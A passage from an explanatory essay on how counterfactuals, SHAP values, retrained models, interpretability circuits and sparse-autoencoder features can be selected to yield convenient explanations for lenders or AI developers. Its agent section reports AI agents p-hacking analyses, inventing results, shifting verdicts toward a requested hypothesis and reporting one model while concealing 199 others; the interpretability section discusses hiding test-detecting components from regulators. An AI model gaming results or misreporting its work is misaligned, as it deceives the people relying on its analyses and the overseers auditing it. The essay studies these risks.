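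A newer solver is faster still. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) tested it on ten data sets with a limit of 900 seconds per search, and reported which processor they used. For one common type of random forest, the median time to a proven optimum was between 1.4 and 11.6 seconds, depending on the data set. Both their solver and OCEAN found and proved the optimum in over 99% of searches on forests of the standard size. If either solver is stopped early, it can calculate how far its current answer could be from the optimum. If the auditor asked for that gap, a lender that had stopped the search at an answer it liked would have to explain it.

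Parmentier and Vidal argue that providers should gradually have to give optimal explanations, because these are "fully specified through their mathematical definition", whatever search finds them. This requirement would remove the choices made during the search, but the provider would still write the definition, including how to measure distance and which edits to permit, and could choose the distance function after seeing the results.

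The provider must also decide whether the answer has to resemble real people. Forests often make arbitrary decisions about combinations of values that hardly anyone has, and the closest accepted version of an applicant may have such a combination. On data about credit card defaults, none of OCEAN's unrestricted answers was plausible. Requiring plausibility raised the average distance between the applicant and the proven optimal answer from 0.03 to 0.56, about 19 times as far. The requirement can also reintroduce randomness, because the solvers judge plausibility with an isolation forest, a set of randomly built trees that flags unusual records. The provider must choose a seed for those trees and a threshold for flagging records. Both papers set the threshold to flag 10% of the training records.

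A definition also doesn't always single out one answer. When two solvers were given the same problem for the same people in the German credit data, without the plausibility requirement, 68% of the answers from Khouna and colleagues' solver were plausible, compared with 72% of OCEAN's. Most likely, some people had several equally close answers and the solvers returned different ones. Ties should be even more common if the definition counts only the number of changed features. Without a tie-breaking rule, the provider can choose the solver that gives the answer it prefers.

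The computation required depends on the model. With a linear score and a distance that adds up the changes, the solver only has to find the feature that moves the score most per unit of distance, and change the next one if the first reaches its limit. For tree ensembles, *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) does most of the computation once in advance and then finds exact answers quickly. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) notes that many problems of this kind are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. Better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for one widely used class of such problems a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. Large neural networks remain difficult, so a lender that uses one will usually have to rely on a search that stops early. If a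 tree ensemble predicts about as well, choosing it would leave the lender less room to select its explanations.

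## Retraining the model until the explanation suits

A lender that can't get the explanation it wants from one model can train another that predicts about equally well. Researchers call the collection of such models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, define it by the loss *L*, which measures how far a model's predictions are from the real outcomes on data kept out of training. If *L*\* is the loss of the best model, the set contains every model *f* with

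*L*(*f*) ≤ (1 + ε) × *L*\*

At a tolerance ε of 1%, a model belongs to the set if its loss is no more than 1% above the best.

### Two records of the same income

Much of the variety within a Rashomon set comes from correlated features. Suppose a lender holds two income figures for each applicant, one that the applicant declared and one that the lender's software calculated from bank deposits. Both figures average €40,000 across applicants, and for most people they differ by only a few hundred euros. One refused applicant declared €30,000, and the software calculated €30,400.

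The four linear models below all give income a total weight of 0.02 per €1,000 but divide it differently. As before, each SHAP value is the weight times the applicant's difference from the average.

| Model | Weight on declared income | Weight on deposits | SHAP value of declared income | SHAP value of deposits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0 | −0.200 | 0 | −0.200 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.100 | −0.096 | −0.196 |
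| C | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.192 | −0.192 |
| D | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.500 | +0.288 | −0.212 |

The applicant's four scores differ by at most 0.02, but the explanations have little in common. Her deposits have no effect in model A, her declared income has no effect in model C, and her low deposits count in her favour in model D.

Suppose model A is the best model, and the gap between the two income figures has a standard deviation of δ and is unrelated to model A's errors. Moving a weight *w* from declared income to deposits raises the mean squared error by *w*²δ². If δ is €500, model D's error is higher than model A's by 0.015², or 0.000225. If model A's error is 0.15, the increase is 0.15%. A tolerance of 1% would allow any weight on deposits between −0.077 and 0.077.

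If the two figures typically differed by €5,000, the same tolerance would allow only a tenth of that range. Declared income would then keep the larger weight in every acceptable model. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated two features with a common cause. Moving credit from one feature to the other did not worsen a model's performance when the features carried identical information, but it did so increasingly as each feature acquired more random variation of its own.

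Sharma and colleagues conclude that nobody can manipulate SHAP values without losing accuracy if all the features are independent. But some manipulation is still possible if a loss of accuracy is tolerated. In the example, a 1% tolerance would let the lender shift the SHAP value of an independent feature by about 0.04 for an applicant one standard deviation from the average.

### An impossibility result for correlated features

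Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of features by overall importance can't always have three desirable properties at once:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model in use gives the first more importance.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

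The proof assumes that the training procedure can produce two models that disagree about which of two features is more important. Say the first model gives more importance to declared income and the second gives more to deposits. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, say declared income. If the ranking is stable, declared income also comes first for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model puts deposits first, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies if the ranking puts deposits first.

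The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that such a pair of models exists. Caraker and colleagues derive this for features that are interchangeable in the data, provided that training has a random element and no built-in preference between them. Each feature then ranks higher half the time. Real features are seldom interchangeable, and a strong correlation is not enough to make their order unstable. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, the applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order remained stable under retraining because age was about three times as important. The claim in the paper's subtitle that no ranking can have all three properties "under collinearity" is therefore too broad, because the features also need to be similarly important.

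A lender that ranks features from a single model gets a complete ranking that is faithful to that model, so nobody can call it false. But the ranking is unstable, because training with another seed might have produced a different one. Averaging over many models restores stability but leaves interchangeable features tied.

### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues measured the instability on a breast cancer data set with 569 patients and 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They used XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. When two features are nearly identical, the first tree may split on either, depending on which records the software randomly sampled. That feature is then credited with most of the information the two share, and later trees gain little by splitting on the other.

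In their main experiment, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models with different seeds and counted a pair of features as unstable if two models disagreed about its order more than 10% of the time. They found 162 unstable pairs (37%), but each seed also changed which patients were in the training and test sets. When they fixed both sets and changed only the seed, 102 pairs (23%) were unstable. A separate experiment with the same training data found only 67, so the figure depends on details of the set-up.

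Even at the 10% threshold, a provider could get the order it wanted without much computation. If two models disagree 10% of the time, about one model in 19 has the less common order. A hospital that wanted that order would have a 95% chance of getting it within 55 retrainings. Caraker and colleagues trained their 50 models in less than ten minutes on one processor core. For the most unstable pairs, where the two orders are about equally common, two or three attempts would usually be enough.

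They also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. The top reason for refusal varied across 25 models for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants. The most common switch was between salary and bonus, which would hardly matter to most applicants. A switch would matter more if one of the two features were sensitive, but the simulation doesn't cover that case.

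Retraining also can't change the explanation of a decision a model has already made, unless the lender quietly replaces the model. The lender's main opportunity comes before deploying a model, when it can compare candidates and choose the one whose explanations suit it best across all applicants. A researcher or expert witness who trains a model for a single report has more freedom, because there are no earlier decisions to explain.

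A survey by Caraker and colleagues suggests that the opportunity is common. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public data sets, and 52 of the data sets (68%) had at least one pair of correlated features whose order was unstable. The rate was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. However, a data set counted even if only one pair among hundreds was unstable, and that pair may involve two features that no recipient would hear about.

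XGBoost's randomness comes from sampling records or features for each tree. With both turned off, all 50 breast cancer models were identical. A provider could still vary the training records, which produced 45 unstable pairs, or switch to a different kind of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models that made the same yes-or-no predictions on 24 data sets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between their SHAP values was below 0.5. Tree-based models mostly agreed with one another but agreed much less with linear models, which can't represent effects that depend on two features together. Two models can refuse the same applicant but give very different scores, so the disagreement may partly reflect different scores, not only different reasons for the same score.

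Language models show the effect too. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2023), Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues trained a French language model 200 times to tell news articles from opinion pieces, changing only the random seed. The 100 most accurate versions scored between 95.4% and 96.6% on the test articles, and the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers then used a method that gives each word a share of the credit for a prediction. Between versions, these shares had a correlation of only 0.15 for one news text and 0.42 for another. One version's explanation emphasised punctuation and conjunctions, while another's emphasised nouns such as "government" and "parties". Two texts are a small sample, but the differences are large. A simple model based on 19 linguistic features gave the same explanation every time, but its accuracy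 was lower, at 88.9%.

### X-hacking

Sharma and colleagues tested how easily a program can search for a model with a convenient explanation, a practice they call X-hacking. They trained a random forest with default settings as a baseline on each of 23 public data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. They considered a model defensible if it was at least as accurate as the baseline. Since they had no explanation of their own to promote, they counted the search as successful if it found a defensible model in which the baseline's most important feature was no longer among the top three.

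Sharma and colleagues first tried selecting from models that had already been trained. They ran Auto-sklearn, a program that tries many kinds of model and settings, for an hour on each data set, optimizing only for accuracy, and then computed SHAP values for the models it produced. For about a third of the data sets, no model met both conditions, while for a similar share, almost every model that beat the baseline met them. In data on heart disease, they could also choose between defensible models in which greater height raised the predicted risk and others in which greater height lowered it.

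Their second approach was a directed search for models with both high accuracy and a low SHAP value for the target. It used the results of earlier models to choose which to try next. For the baseline's most important feature, it found a suitable model within an hour on 15 of the 23 data sets. It took under six minutes on 14 of those and 55 minutes on the other, the German credit data. The median time was 47 seconds, and the shortest was three seconds.

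These times come from a computing cluster, where the search used up to 292 processors at once. A search with the median time of 47 seconds could therefore take one processor nearly four hours, or a laptop with eight processors about half an hour, which is still practical for anybody. Sharma and colleagues describe the directed search as ten times faster than selecting afterwards, but their comparison assumes that the analyst waits the full hour before looking at any explanations. An analyst could instead check each model as soon as the program finished it.

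The directed search also ran for 12 hours on each of 92 features, the four most important in each data set. Sharma and colleagues compared it with a search that picked settings at random. Directing the search helps, but a random search often works as well. When the directed search did better, it matched the random search's best result three hours earlier on average, and when it did worse, it was 55 minutes behind.

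For 20 of the 92 features, neither search found a defensible model, and Sharma and colleagues call these features robust. But a defensible model had to match the baseline's accuracy, so a search could have failed because that accuracy was hard to match, regardless of how the feature's SHAP value changed. The result also doesn't show that the searches could push the other 72 features out of the top three, because it measured only how low their SHAP values could go.

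The baseline is the weakest part of the design. Few careful analysts would settle for a random forest with default settings, and a model that beats it may give a different explanation because it has learned something the baseline missed. Reporting that model would be good practice. A test of whether selection distorts the explanation should compare the chosen model with the most accurate one the search found. The accuracy figures are also imprecise. The test set held 200 of the 1,000 applicants in the German credit data, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about three percentage points, and some models may have beaten the baseline by luck.

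SHAP's sampling noise could also account for some of the changes. Sharma and colleagues used 50 background rows and 100 test rows, with one seed throughout, and don't report repeating the SHAP calculation for any model, so they can't separate changes in the models from sampling noise. A control experiment by Caraker and colleagues suggests that noise is the smaller problem. With 50 background rows, recomputing SHAP for one neural network made 11% of feature pairs unstable, whereas retraining the network made 87% unstable. Still, a search for low SHAP values also favours models whose values came out low by chance. Recomputing the selected model's values with new rows would have shown how much of the reduction was real.

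The choice of search program also affects how much explanations vary. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) compared two popular programs for automated model building, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 data sets. H2O produced fewer good models, but their explanations varied more, which makes H2O users considerably more exposed to X-hacking. A longer list of good models therefore doesn't necessarily give a provider more explanations to choose from.

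### Searching over ordinary modelling choices

Chou and colleagues used a stronger baseline. They first simulated an honest analyst with no stake in the result, who tries several hundred combinations of data preparation, model type, settings and seed, and keeps the best. They then simulated a motivated analyst, who trains between 2,398 and 2,782 models per data set and may use any whose Brier score is close enough to the honest analyst's. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not.

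They measured the share of people for whom at least one acceptable model reversed the decision. The data sets cover applicants for home-equity credit (HELOC), criminal defendants (COMPAS), people in the US census (Adult) and German loan applicants.

| Data set | Reversible at 0.1% tolerance | At 1% | At 5% | At 1%, with several metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0% | 12.8% | 61.9% | 9.3% |
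| COMPAS | 25.4% | 38.4% | 75.8% | 22.9% |
| Adult | 1.7% | 4.6% | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| German credit | 41.5% | 48.5% | 68.5% | 35.0% |

For the last column, a model also had to do well on four other measures: how well it ranked people, how closely its average prediction matched the average outcome, how well its high and low probabilities fitted the outcomes, and how evenly it gave favourable decisions to different groups. These requirements cut the share of reversible decisions by between a quarter and two-fifths, so most of those decisions could still be reversed.

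In the German data, an analyst may need to search very little. Only 12 models were within 0.1% of the honest analyst's, but between them they could reverse 41.5% of decisions. Chou and colleagues scored those models on just 200 applicants, too few to tell reliably which of several similar models is best. A tight tolerance therefore offers less protection when the data set is small.

These shares count the decisions a provider could reverse for one person at a time, using a different model for each. A lender that uses one model for everybody can't reverse all of them at once. The shares also measure reversed decisions, whereas a lender that wants a better explanation for a refusal has to keep the refusal. The share of reversible explanations could be higher, since models that agree on a decision often disagree about the reasons, but Chou and colleagues didn't measure it.

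Their study of California wildfires comes closer to an explanation. They trained models to predict extreme fire growth from weather and land conditions, then replaced the temperature and related values with estimates for a pre-industrial climate. The drop in the average prediction gives the share of the risk attributable to climate change. SHAP does much the same when it replaces an applicant's income with other people's.

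The honest analyst's model attributed 32% of the risk to climate change. Other models within 1% of its Brier score gave estimates from −11% to 48%. Also testing the models on the additional metrics narrowed the range to between 1% and 32%, but an oil company defending a lawsuit could still have reported that climate change had almost no effect.

All the models in this search came from ordinary training. Chou and colleagues also show that a provider can do more by editing a trained model's parameters directly, though that is tampering rather than selection.

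### When AI agents run the search

Sharma and colleagues had to write their own search program, but an analyst can now ask an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs its own code, to try one analysis after another. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) measured how much such agents' conclusions vary. One of its three questions was whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. In an earlier study, 29 teams of human researchers had answered this question from the same data, and 20 found significant evidence of bias. Such studies take months or years to organise. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 automated analyses, each limited to an hour, using four language models from 2025.

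They also varied the instructions. Some agents received a neutral request, some were told the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and some were encouraged to look for supporting results. Depending on the data set, the most strongly encouraged agents supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than those told it was implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible made much less difference, so an analyst who mentions an expected result risks less than one who asks the agent to find it.

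A separate language model read the full record of each run and rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented results. It rejected 57% of runs by the most strongly encouraged agents and 23% of runs by agents with neutral instructions. This narrowed the gap between the two groups' conclusions but didn't close it. A provider could also use such a checker to discard the runs that fail, then choose whichever passing run suits it.

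Agents don't always comply with such requests. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that leading agents refused to select results in one setting but p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told two agents to choose, from several defensible approaches, the result closest to a hypothesis. One agent changed its final verdict but left its estimates largely unchanged. The other agent's share of significant positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. A reader could have caught the first agent's bias by checking its verdict against its estimates, but bias is harder to catch when selection has shaped the estimates.

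The problem has already appeared in commercial use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse trials of product changes. In several sessions it suggested p-hacking techniques, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. Some users got the exclusions they wanted by asking whether there were valid reasons to exclude a particular date. Analysts' time used to limit how many comparisons anyone could make, and the agent has removed that limit.

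These studies of agents concern statistical estimates, not SHAP values. But Sharma and colleagues needed only a standard optimiser to search for explanations, so an agent should easily be able to do the same. Chou and colleagues also warn that an agent told to optimise a metric could end up choosing a convenient model without anyone intending it.

For example, a bank that wants a fairer credit model might ask an agent to improve its current one while keeping the SHAP value of gender below a set limit. The agent trains 200 models and returns the most accurate one that meets the limit. That model may really depend less on gender, or it may rely instead on part-time work and a few other features that together reveal gender almost as well as the gender feature itself. Both kinds meet the limit, and the agent has no instruction to prefer the first. If it reports only the model it chose, the bank's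 staff may not know that it trained 199 others.

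## Seeds and settings in explanations of language models' internal workings

A bank can train 200 credit models in a few hours, but a company that has spent months training a large language model can't easily retrain it to get a better explanation. The company can still choose how to explain the model it has. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a model by breaking down its computation, also use pipelines with seeds and settings.

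Some of this work produces circuits, each a subset of the model's components that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. Other work uses sparse autoencoders, small separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) as combinations of a few learned directions. Researchers call these directions features, though they aren't inputs to the model, as income or age might be. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name, such as percentages or legal language.

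Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and use the list to check safety properties, such as that the model "will never lie". Suppose a developer wants to assure a regulator that its model refuses dangerous requests whether or not it detects that it is being tested. The developer could publish the circuit for refusals and point out that no component in it responds to signs of a test. Before relying on this, the regulator would want to know how easily another run could have produced a circuit with a component that does.

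### How researchers find a circuit

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 32,491 connections between its components by one common way of counting, and a circuit might keep 20 of them. To choose the 20, researchers start with a task. In the greater-than task, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" and should continue with a number above 45. The pipeline then has three steps:

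1. Score each connection on each sentence. Researchers run the model normally, then run it again with one connection carrying the signal it would have carried if the first year had been 1301. If the model's preference for valid years falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the connection scores −0.1.
2. Average each connection's scores over many sentences.
3. Keep the connections with the largest averages, ignoring the sign, and discard the rest.

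Exact scoring takes two runs per connection for each sentence, or about 65 million runs for 1,000 sentences, so researchers usually estimate the scores. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in a connection's signal by the output's sensitivity to that signal. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the sensitivity over several steps, as Integrated Gradients does.

The developer therefore has to choose which sentences to use, how to alter them, and which estimator, kind of average and cut-off to apply. The developer can also replace a connection's signal with an average instead of the signal from an altered sentence. Each choice has reasonable alternatives.

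### How much circuits change

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much the choice of sentences matters. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, one trained to follow instructions. The models had to do the greater-than task, work out who received something, and match a verb to its subject. For each combination of model and task, they made 100 new data sets by drawing sentences at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and ran EAP-IG on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

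| Task | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | not listed | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Who received it | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject and verb | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The average overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14 connections at that overlap, and about ten at an overlap of 0.33. The perfect score for GPT-2 Small is weak evidence of stability, because the circuit for that task nearly always had just one connection in a separate comparison of settings. Without that score, the average falls to 0.50, and no other combination reaches the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

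Circuits agreed much better, with an overlap of about 0.8, when Méloux and colleagues generated new sentences or paraphrased the old ones. It isn't clear why resampling the same sentences should change a circuit more than replacing them. The circuits found from resampled sentences were also less accurate, sometimes much less, so the experiments may differ in more than the source of their sentences.

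Changing the settings can have a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations on the instruction-trained Llama and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. For the greater-than task, the typical circuit had 28 connections, and its output differed from the full model's on 19% of inputs. Another configuration produced a circuit with ten connections, whose output differed on 20%. The two circuits shared only three of their 35 distinct connections (an overlap of 0.086), yet a developer could defend either one by its accuracy.

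They found a similarly low overlap (0.071) for the task about who received something, but those circuits gave different answers from the full model on about 70% of inputs. Circuits that fail to reproduce the model's behaviour aren't rival explanations of it, so the greater-than result is much better evidence.

Méloux and colleagues also varied several settings at once for GPT-2 Small on the greater-than task and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of them. A handful were in more than 80% of the circuits, but 370 of the 464 were in fewer than 30%. If the developer wants to hide one of the handful, changing the settings will seldom remove it, but most of the others would be easy to remove this way. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts every connection equally, so it could understate the reliability of a circuit that keeps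 the same core connections while the rest change.

### Why a cut-off magnifies small differences

Part of the instability comes from the scores themselves. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for GPT-2 Small, a connection's score typically varied between sentences by about half its average. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

Because of the cut-off, a small difference in score can then decide whether a connection appears in the circuit. Suppose the pipeline keeps the 20 highest-scoring connections, and the true average scores of the 20th and 21st are 0.050 and 0.049. If each score's standard deviation equals its average, using 100 sentences gives each estimate a standard error of about 0.005. With independent errors, the 21st connection would outscore the 20th in about 44% of data sets. A developer that wanted to keep the 20th connection out of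 the circuit would have a 97% chance of succeeding by trying up to six data sets.

One such swap lowers the overlap between two circuits from 1 to 0.90, and five lower it to 0.60, even if no score changes by more than a few thousandths. Using 10,000 sentences would cut the chance of a swap to about 8%. More sentences would not reduce the differences caused by the choice of estimator or alteration, because those choices change the quantity that the scores estimate.

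### Attempts at more stable circuits

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of the instability to how EAP-IG averages the output's sensitivity across steps. It weights every step equally, even if the connection's signal changes a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method, CEAP, weights each step by how much the signal changes in it.

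An example adapted from their proof shows the difference. Over three steps, one signal rises by ⅓, 1 and ⅓, and the output's sensitivity to it is 1, 0 and 1. Its real effect is ⅓ + 0 + ⅓, or about 0.67, but EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 1⅔ by the average sensitivity of ⅔, which gives about 1.11. A second signal rises by 1 at each step, and the output's sensitivity to it is always ⅓. Its real effect is 1, and EAP-IG calculates this correctly. CEAP calculates both effects correctly, while EAP-IG ranks the first signal higher even though the second has the larger effect.

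Wu and colleagues compared the methods on four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. For each task they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. Overall, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they did not consistently reproduce the model's behaviour better.

CEAP also does not solve a larger problem, which is that a circuit can depend on how the prompts are phrased. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, prompts with different sentence patterns often had very different circuits. In one case, two circuits for choosing plural verbs had 712 and 754 connections and shared about 164. The first prompt's circuit favoured a singular verb when applied to the second prompt, whereas the full model favoured a plural one. Averaging over many prompts hides such differences, which may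 be why paraphrasing had less effect in the tests by Méloux and colleagues. A developer can therefore influence the circuit by choosing how to phrase the test prompts. Wu and colleagues doubt that any circuit can cover every phrasing of a task.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee. Their method takes any circuit-finding algorithm, runs it 1,000 times on random subsets of the examples, and keeps only the components that almost every run selects. In their default settings for image classifiers, each run drops each example with 60% probability, and a component must appear in more than 95% of runs.

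Suppose an auditor replaces one example. This can affect only the 40% of runs that keep it, so the component must still appear in more than 55%, a majority. Two replacements could affect 64% of runs (1 − 0.6²), so the guarantee covers one change and no more. In general, with deletion probability *p* and threshold τ, it covers *r* changes if

*p*^*r* ≥ 1.5 − τ

Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes with larger data sets. By this formula, each run must delete nearly 99% of the examples to reach 59.

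On three language tasks with GPT-2 Small, certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits while using 58%, 38% and 75% fewer connections. The paper's headline gain of up to 56% in accuracy comes from image classifiers. Reusing intermediate results keeps the compute for 1,000 runs to about 2.4 times that for one. Anani and colleagues disclose that they tried several deletion rates and thresholds for each language task and reported the best configuration, so readers can take this selection into account.

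The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not changes to the estimator, the alteration or the number of connections the algorithm aims to keep. A developer could certify a circuit under each of several estimators and publish only the circuit it preferred, and that circuit's certificate would still be valid.

### Features that depend on the seed

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations *h* into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild *h* from *z*:

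*z* = σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)  and  *ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Here σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. In the popular TopK version, it keeps only the *k* largest. Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* to bring *ĥ* close to *h*. Each entry of *z* is one feature, and the full set of features is called a dictionary. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers collect texts that activate it and usually have a language model describe what the texts have in common. Developers have trained such dictionaries for models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

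Training starts from random weights, and Paulo and Belrose tested how much the features depend on them. Features come in no particular order, so they first used an algorithm to pair the features of two dictionaries, maximizing the average similarity of the pairs. They did this once with the encoder's directions, which determine when a feature activates, and once with the decoder's, which determine what it adds to the rebuilt activations. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

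Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, which differed only in their seed, shared just 30% of their features. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia, and about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to words common in formal and legal texts, such as disclaimers and court documents, and its description predicted its activations well. The nearest feature in the other dictionary responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A developer that published only the second dictionary could truthfully report that this dictionary contained no close match for the legal feature.

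### Whether the unstable features matter

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue that features that appear with only some seeds matter little. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2, changing only the seed, and counted how often each feature had a close match in the others. About 52% were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. These shares aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the model and dictionary were different and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

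Unstable features activated less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features still harmed the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

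Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different dictionaries occupy largely the same region of the activation space. Similarly, two surveyors can describe every position on a map without sharing a direction, if one measures along north and east and the other along north-east and north-west. In an artificial test, the researchers placed 20 of 100 known features in a single plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

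If this explanation is right, changing the seed gives a developer different names for the same content more often than it removes content. The names still matter in a safety report, because a regulator reads the descriptions rather than the vectors they describe. The average effect on ordinary text is also a poor guide to safety. A feature that responds to signs that the model is being tested might activate once in a million words, so removing it would barely change the average, even if the feature completely altered the model's behaviour when it activated.

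The developer's chance of getting a dictionary without an unwanted feature depends on how stable that feature is. An unstable feature will probably be missing from the next dictionary. If a stable feature has a 95% chance of reappearing each time, the developer needs to train 59 dictionaries for a 95% chance that at least one lacks it. That takes far more computing than 59 runs of SHAP, though Gerasimov and colleagues trained more than 59 dictionaries for a small model.

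Changing the training method can make features more stable. In the same study, an older kind of sparse autoencoder, which penalises activity instead of keeping the *k* largest entries, had almost no unstable features. But it explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the main TopK version, so a developer has a good reason to use TopK even though its features are less stable.

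Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalized large weights when training TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M. Across three seeds, the share of surviving features common to the dictionaries rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, about 90% of the features did not survive. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 remained, so the number of shared features rose only from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have much the same effect. A developer could also influence which features survive by varying the penalty's strength.

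More training data reduces the effect of the seed, but a developer may see little reason to use it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) with a reference trained on 500 million. For one kind of dictionary on Google's Gemma 2 2B, all three rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the reference. Yet the share of features that closely matched the reference was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. The usual quality score would therefore not reveal that a developer had changed most of the features by changing the amount of data. More data also does not remove the effect of the seed entirely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% by ten billion tokens.

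### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A developer with several dictionaries or circuits might publish the one that makes the most sense, but an explanation can make sense even when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested a great many small regions of the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions appeared by chance to respond to the people's emotions.

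The paper cites research in which feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights and found that descriptions of the features could still predict their activations well. But the features no longer reappeared across seeds, which revealed a problem that the quality of the descriptions had not.

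The most convincing of several explanations therefore may not describe anything the model learned. Choosing it also makes the multiple-testing problem from the salmon study harder to correct, because the correction has to account for tests that nobody reported.

The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. Twenty are enough for a test at the 5% level, since a result that is no better than random has only a 1 in 21 chance of beating all of them. For the test to be valid, the developer must repeat its whole search on each randomised network. If it picked the best of 50 dictionaries for the real network, it should compare that dictionary with the best of 50 for each randomised network.

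More than one explanation could pass the test. The paper notes that a large network may have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so different circuits can all be correct. Its proposed framework requires researchers to report how they define the question, though they can still choose a definition that makes their preferred explanation come out best.

### What developers disclose

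All these studies measured how much room there is for selective reporting. None of them found a developer reporting selectively, and none searched for a circuit that lacked a particular component, as Sharma and colleagues searched for models with convenient SHAP values. Such a search might succeed more often than the average overlaps suggest, or it might fail if the component belongs to the stable core. The circuit studies of language models also used simple tasks and models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, so their figures may not apply to how a leading model refuses a dangerous request.

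A regulator could account for selection if developers reported how many runs they had made. Méloux and colleagues observe that researchers frequently publish explanations of this kind without any measure of their stability. Even the seed can be hard to find. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned through personal communication with DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in the collection started from the same seed. They think another group's success in matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on this shared seed.

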